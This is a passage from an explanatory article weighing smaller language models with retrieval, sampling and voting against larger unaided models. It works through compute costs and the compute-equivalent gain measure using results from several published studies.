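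This ratio peaked at about 42% for the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and was lower for the largest model. The drop is weak evidence that the largest model used the retrieved text less well, because the paper defines the rescue rate over only the questions a model missed, but the share of chunks with answers over all questions. Answers to the questions a large model misses are probably also harder to retrieve, as they were for GPT-3 on PopQA, which would lower the model's ratio even if it used the retrieved text perfectly.

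The benefit of more documents also shrank quickly. Adding the first part let the models correctly answer between 16% and 21% of the questions they had missed, and adding the second let them answer only another 3% to 4%. Beyond about five parts, Ning and colleagues could not distinguish further gains from chance.

### Small models with retrieval, large models without

In *RA-DIT*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's first Llama models on 20 datasets with background text, much of it retrieved, added to the prompts. With more than one retrieved passage, the 7-billion-parameter version outperformed the ordinary 65-billion-parameter model without retrieval on several tasks. With retrieval, the performance gap between model sizes was smallest on simple fact look-up, while larger models kept a clear advantage on HotpotQA and a dialogue task.

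The unaided large model was sometimes easy to beat. On T-REx, a test of single facts, it scored 1.2% with no solved examples in the prompt and 52.3% with five, so the first score greatly understates its ability to recall facts. Training also accounts for part of the small model's success. The 65-billion-parameter model averaged 16.6% on six tasks without solved examples. Training alone raised this to 29.0%, ten retrieved passages alone to 44.3%, and both together to 51.0%.

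The small model did not necessarily use less compute either. Lin and colleagues ran the model separately on each passage and combined the answers, giving more weight to passages the retriever rated as more relevant. Ten passages therefore required ten runs, which for a 7-billion-parameter model took about as much compute as one run of the large model on a prompt of the same length.

A formula relating accuracy to both model size and retrieval could show how much of one replaces the other. Zhou, Ao and colleagues, in *Inference Scaling Law for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, a paper at the 2026 AAAI conference, looked for one. They gave 50 retrieved documents to OPT models with 1.3 to 30 billion parameters and fitted the curve

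score = *C* − *B* × *S*^(−*α*),

where *S* is the model's size in millions of parameters and *C* is the score that an infinitely large model would approach. The score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit for answers that share words with the reference. The last two columns show what the curve predicts.

| Test | *C* | *B* | *α* | Score at 1.3 billion | Score at 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
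| Natural Questions | 0.298 | 0.294 | 0.223 | 0.239 | 0.268 |
| TriviaQA | 0.266 | 0.248 | 0.159 | 0.187 | 0.218 |
| WebQuestions | 0.362 | 0.252 | 0.118 | 0.254 | 0.287 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 0.468 | 0.198 | 0.255 | 0.436 | 0.454 |

Making the model 23 times larger adds only 0.02 to 0.03 to the score. These are old models that were not trained for the tasks, so newer ones could improve faster as they grow. The curve also doesn't show how many extra parameters would match the gain from retrieval, because Zhou and colleagues give no scores without retrieval.

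They then combined the size of the retriever (*S*ᵣ), the size of the model (*S*), the number of documents and the length of the prompt in one formula:

score = *A* / (1 + e^(−*z*)) + *δ*,

*z* = *α*ᵣ ln *S*ᵣ + *α*ₘ ln *S* + a term for documents + a term for prompt length − *B*.

A developer would need this formula to weigh a larger model against more documents, but it does not work with the published values. For Natural Questions, these include *A* = 0.750, *δ* = 0.201 and *B* = 9.999. Even for the largest models in the study, *z* is then about −8, which makes the first part of the score almost zero. The formula therefore gives a score of about 0.20 at every size, which contradicts the simpler curve. There may be a misprint. Zhou and colleagues also caution that the combined fit is not always reliable.

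### Ten small answers or one large one

A common rule, which *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) uses, puts the computation for running a model at

2 × parameters × tokens.

Suppose an answer takes 300 tokens. Generating ten answers with a 7-billion-parameter model takes 2 × 7 billion × 3,000, or 42 trillion, operations, the same number as generating one answer with a 70-billion-parameter model (2 × 70 billion × 300). The same amount of computation therefore allows either a vote among ten small-model answers or a single large-model answer.

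*Do We Truly Need So Many Samples?* (Chen, Xun and colleagues, 2026) compares small and large models on MathBench, a set of mathematics questions. Its method, ModelSwitch, uses two small models. The first generates half the allowed samples. If they all agree, the system returns that answer. Otherwise the second model generates the other half, and the system holds a vote that gives more weight to the model whose answers agree more with each other. The last column applies the rule above, assuming answers of equal length.

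| System | Samples | Accuracy | Computation, relative to one Llama 70B answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 1 | 68.7% | 1 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 7 | 69% | 0.8–0.9 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 48 | 75% | 5.5–6.2 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 512 | 73.7% | 66 |

Gemma 2 beat the large model by 5 points, but at about 66 times the cost. Switching between two small models matched the large one at slightly lower cost. However, the large model was sampled only once and might also have scored higher with voting.

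ModelSwitch also relies on agreement as a sign of correctness. Chen and colleagues found a moderate to strong link between agreement and correctness for six models on mathematics problems, but Bahuguna found almost none for Llama 3 on graduate-level science questions. The method may therefore save less on questions that small models usually get wrong.

In *Inference Scaling Laws*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared different sizes of model within the same family over a wide range of amounts of computation. They used a weighted vote, in which solutions count for more when a separate reward model scores them higher. On GSM8K, small Pythia models did best with little computation, but their accuracy then levelled off and larger ones overtook them. On competition mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter Llemma stayed ahead of the 34-billion-parameter version until it had generated 128 solutions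 per problem.

From the Pythia results they estimated the best model size *N* for a budget of *C* operations per question:

log₁₀ *C* = 1.19 log₁₀ *N* + 2.03.

The best model size is about 1.7 billion parameters for a compute budget of 10 trillion operations and about 11 billion for 100 trillion, so the number of tokens the model can process rises only from about 3,000 to 4,400. Most of a larger budget should therefore go to a larger model and little to extra samples, although Wu and colleagues emphasise the advantages of small models.

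They also report that the smaller Llemma needed about half as much computation as the larger one for similar accuracy. But their figures seem to leave out the reward model, which had 34 billion parameters. For both Llemma models, the reported computation corresponds to about 280 tokens per solution if we count only the model writing the solutions. The last column below adds the estimated computation for the reward model to read each solution once. REBASE is the researchers' own method, which scores unfinished solutions and continues the promising ones more often.

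| Model and method | Solutions | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Reported operations (trillions) | Estimate with reward model (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, ordinary sampling | 256 | 45.5% | 1,000 | 5,900 |
| 34 billion, ordinary sampling | 64 | 46.7% | 1,210 | 2,420 |
| 7 billion, REBASE | 32 | 46.8% | 148 | 870 |
| 34 billion, REBASE | 32 | 49.2% | 708 | 1,420 |

With ordinary sampling, the small model uses slightly less compute than the large one in the reported figures, but more than twice as much once the reward model is included. With REBASE, the small model matches the results of 64 ordinary samples from the large model using about a third of the compute, including the reward model.

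The Minerva results of Lewkowycz and colleagues allow a rough comparison using plain voting, which needs no reward model. On GSM8K, the 62-billion-parameter model scored 68.5% with 100 votes, while the 540-billion-parameter model scored 58.8% with one chain, but the smaller model used about 11 times as much compute. The first few votes usually bring most of the gain, so ten might have been enough to outscore the larger model with nearly equal compute. The 8-billion-parameter model reached only 28.4% with 100 votes, compared with 52.4% for the 62-billion-parameter model with one chain.

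Extra votes can lower accuracy when time is limited. In a mathematics contest that allowed five hours on one graphics processor, *Model Capability Dominates* reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 39.3 and gpt-oss-20b scored 31.0, both with eight votes per problem. Raising the smaller model's votes to 32 cut its score to 26 because each attempt had less time.

### Costs that the rule leaves out

The rule counts arithmetic but not memory, and a 70-billion-parameter model needs about ten times as much memory as a 7-billion-parameter one. It also overstates the arithmetic needed by models that use only some of their parameters for each token. For example, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 needs less arithmetic per token than the 4-billion-parameter version.

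Long prompts can favour either the smaller or the larger model. A model that samples ten answers to one prompt can process the prompt once and reuse the result. If both models read the same 2,048-token prompt and write 300-token answers, ten samples from the 7-billion-parameter model take about a fifth as much computation as one answer from the 70-billion-parameter model.

The comparison changes if only the small model reads retrieved text. Suppose the small model reads a 2,048-token prompt, the large model reads a 50-token question, and each writes 64 tokens. The small model's compute is proportional to 7 × 2,112, or 14,784, and the large model's to 70 × 114, or 7,980. The small model with retrieval therefore uses nearly twice as much compute as the large model without it.

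The search itself takes little computation. Ning and colleagues estimate that searching one part of their collection takes about 7 million operations, while their smallest model needs 1.7 trillion to read the results and answer. Their estimate leaves out building and storing the index, which may matter more for a collection of hundreds of millions of pages.

Shorter prompts can restore the small model's advantage. In *Less is More for RAG*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept only the passages that made a model more certain of its next words. In a typical test with several passages, this cut the final prompt by 76% to 79% and raised the average F1 score by a relative 12% to 20%. With a cut of this size, the small model in the example would cost less than half as much as the large one. However, the method first runs the model on each candidate passage, and the reported saving excludes those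 runs.

### Compute-equivalent gain

These comparisons all use different tests and models. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed the compute-equivalent gain as a common scale for such results. It is *C*′/*C*, where *C* is the computation used to train the model and *C*′ is the training computation that a model of the same kind would need to match the aided model's performance without the aid. The compute multiplier that Fang and colleagues later calculated for retrieval is the same measure.

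On GSM8K, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored 29.9% with chain-of-thought prompting, while the 540-billion-parameter version scored 17.9% without it. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger model took about nine times as much computation to train. Chain-of-thought prompting therefore helped the smaller model at least as much as that extra computation would have. Davidson and colleagues used published results to make similar estimates for other techniques.

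| Aid | Test | Smaller model with the aid | Larger model it beat | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Predicting Wikipedia text | 172 million | 7.5 billion | At least 43 |
| Retrieval | Predicting web text | 425 million | 7.5 billion | At least 17 |
| Chain of thought | Joining letters from words | 8 billion | 540 billion | At least 67 |
| 1,000 times as many samples | Programming contests | 300 million | 9 billion | Over 100 |

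On two other text-prediction tests, retrieval made almost no difference. The programming result does not apply to voting, because the system ran its candidate programs on example tests to filter out wrong ones.

A high estimated gain can also mean that the larger model performed poorly for its size. Google trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, so Davidson and colleagues think their estimates for chain-of-thought prompting are too high. They found smaller gains with another set of models. For an 8-billion-parameter Minerva model with both mathematical training and voting, one estimation method gave a gain of 1.2 million on competition mathematics, which they consider implausible. The gain can also change with model size, as it did in Fang and colleagues' experiment.

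The scale covers only training compute, not the compute used for each answer. Training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens FLOPs, three times as much per token as answering. A model's answers therefore use more compute in total than its training did once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. With ten samples per question, it reaches that point after about a tenth as many questions. An aid that replaces training but multiplies the compute per answer is therefore more worthwhile for a model that answers few questions.

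### Where substitution stops

Voting can only choose among answers that the model produces. With many samples, it selects the model's most likely answer even if that answer is wrong, as *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) also proves. A model that never learned who directed *The White Suit* will rarely produce the name in 512 attempts, but one Wikipedia paragraph could supply it.

Retrieved documents can supply facts that a model lacks, but the model still has to reason from them. In the problem about cutting 4 feet of wire into 6-inch pieces, a retrieved page could supply the fact that a foot is 12 inches, but the model would still have to convert the length and divide. In the experiment by Ning and colleagues, more text did not make up for a very small model. The 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 25.1% on Natural Questions with all 12 parts of the collection, while the 4-billion-parameter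 model scored 28.5% with only one part. The gap can be much wider when a question requires connecting several facts, as it was between Gemma 2 and GPT-4o on MuSiQue, even when the supplied text was sufficient to answer the question.
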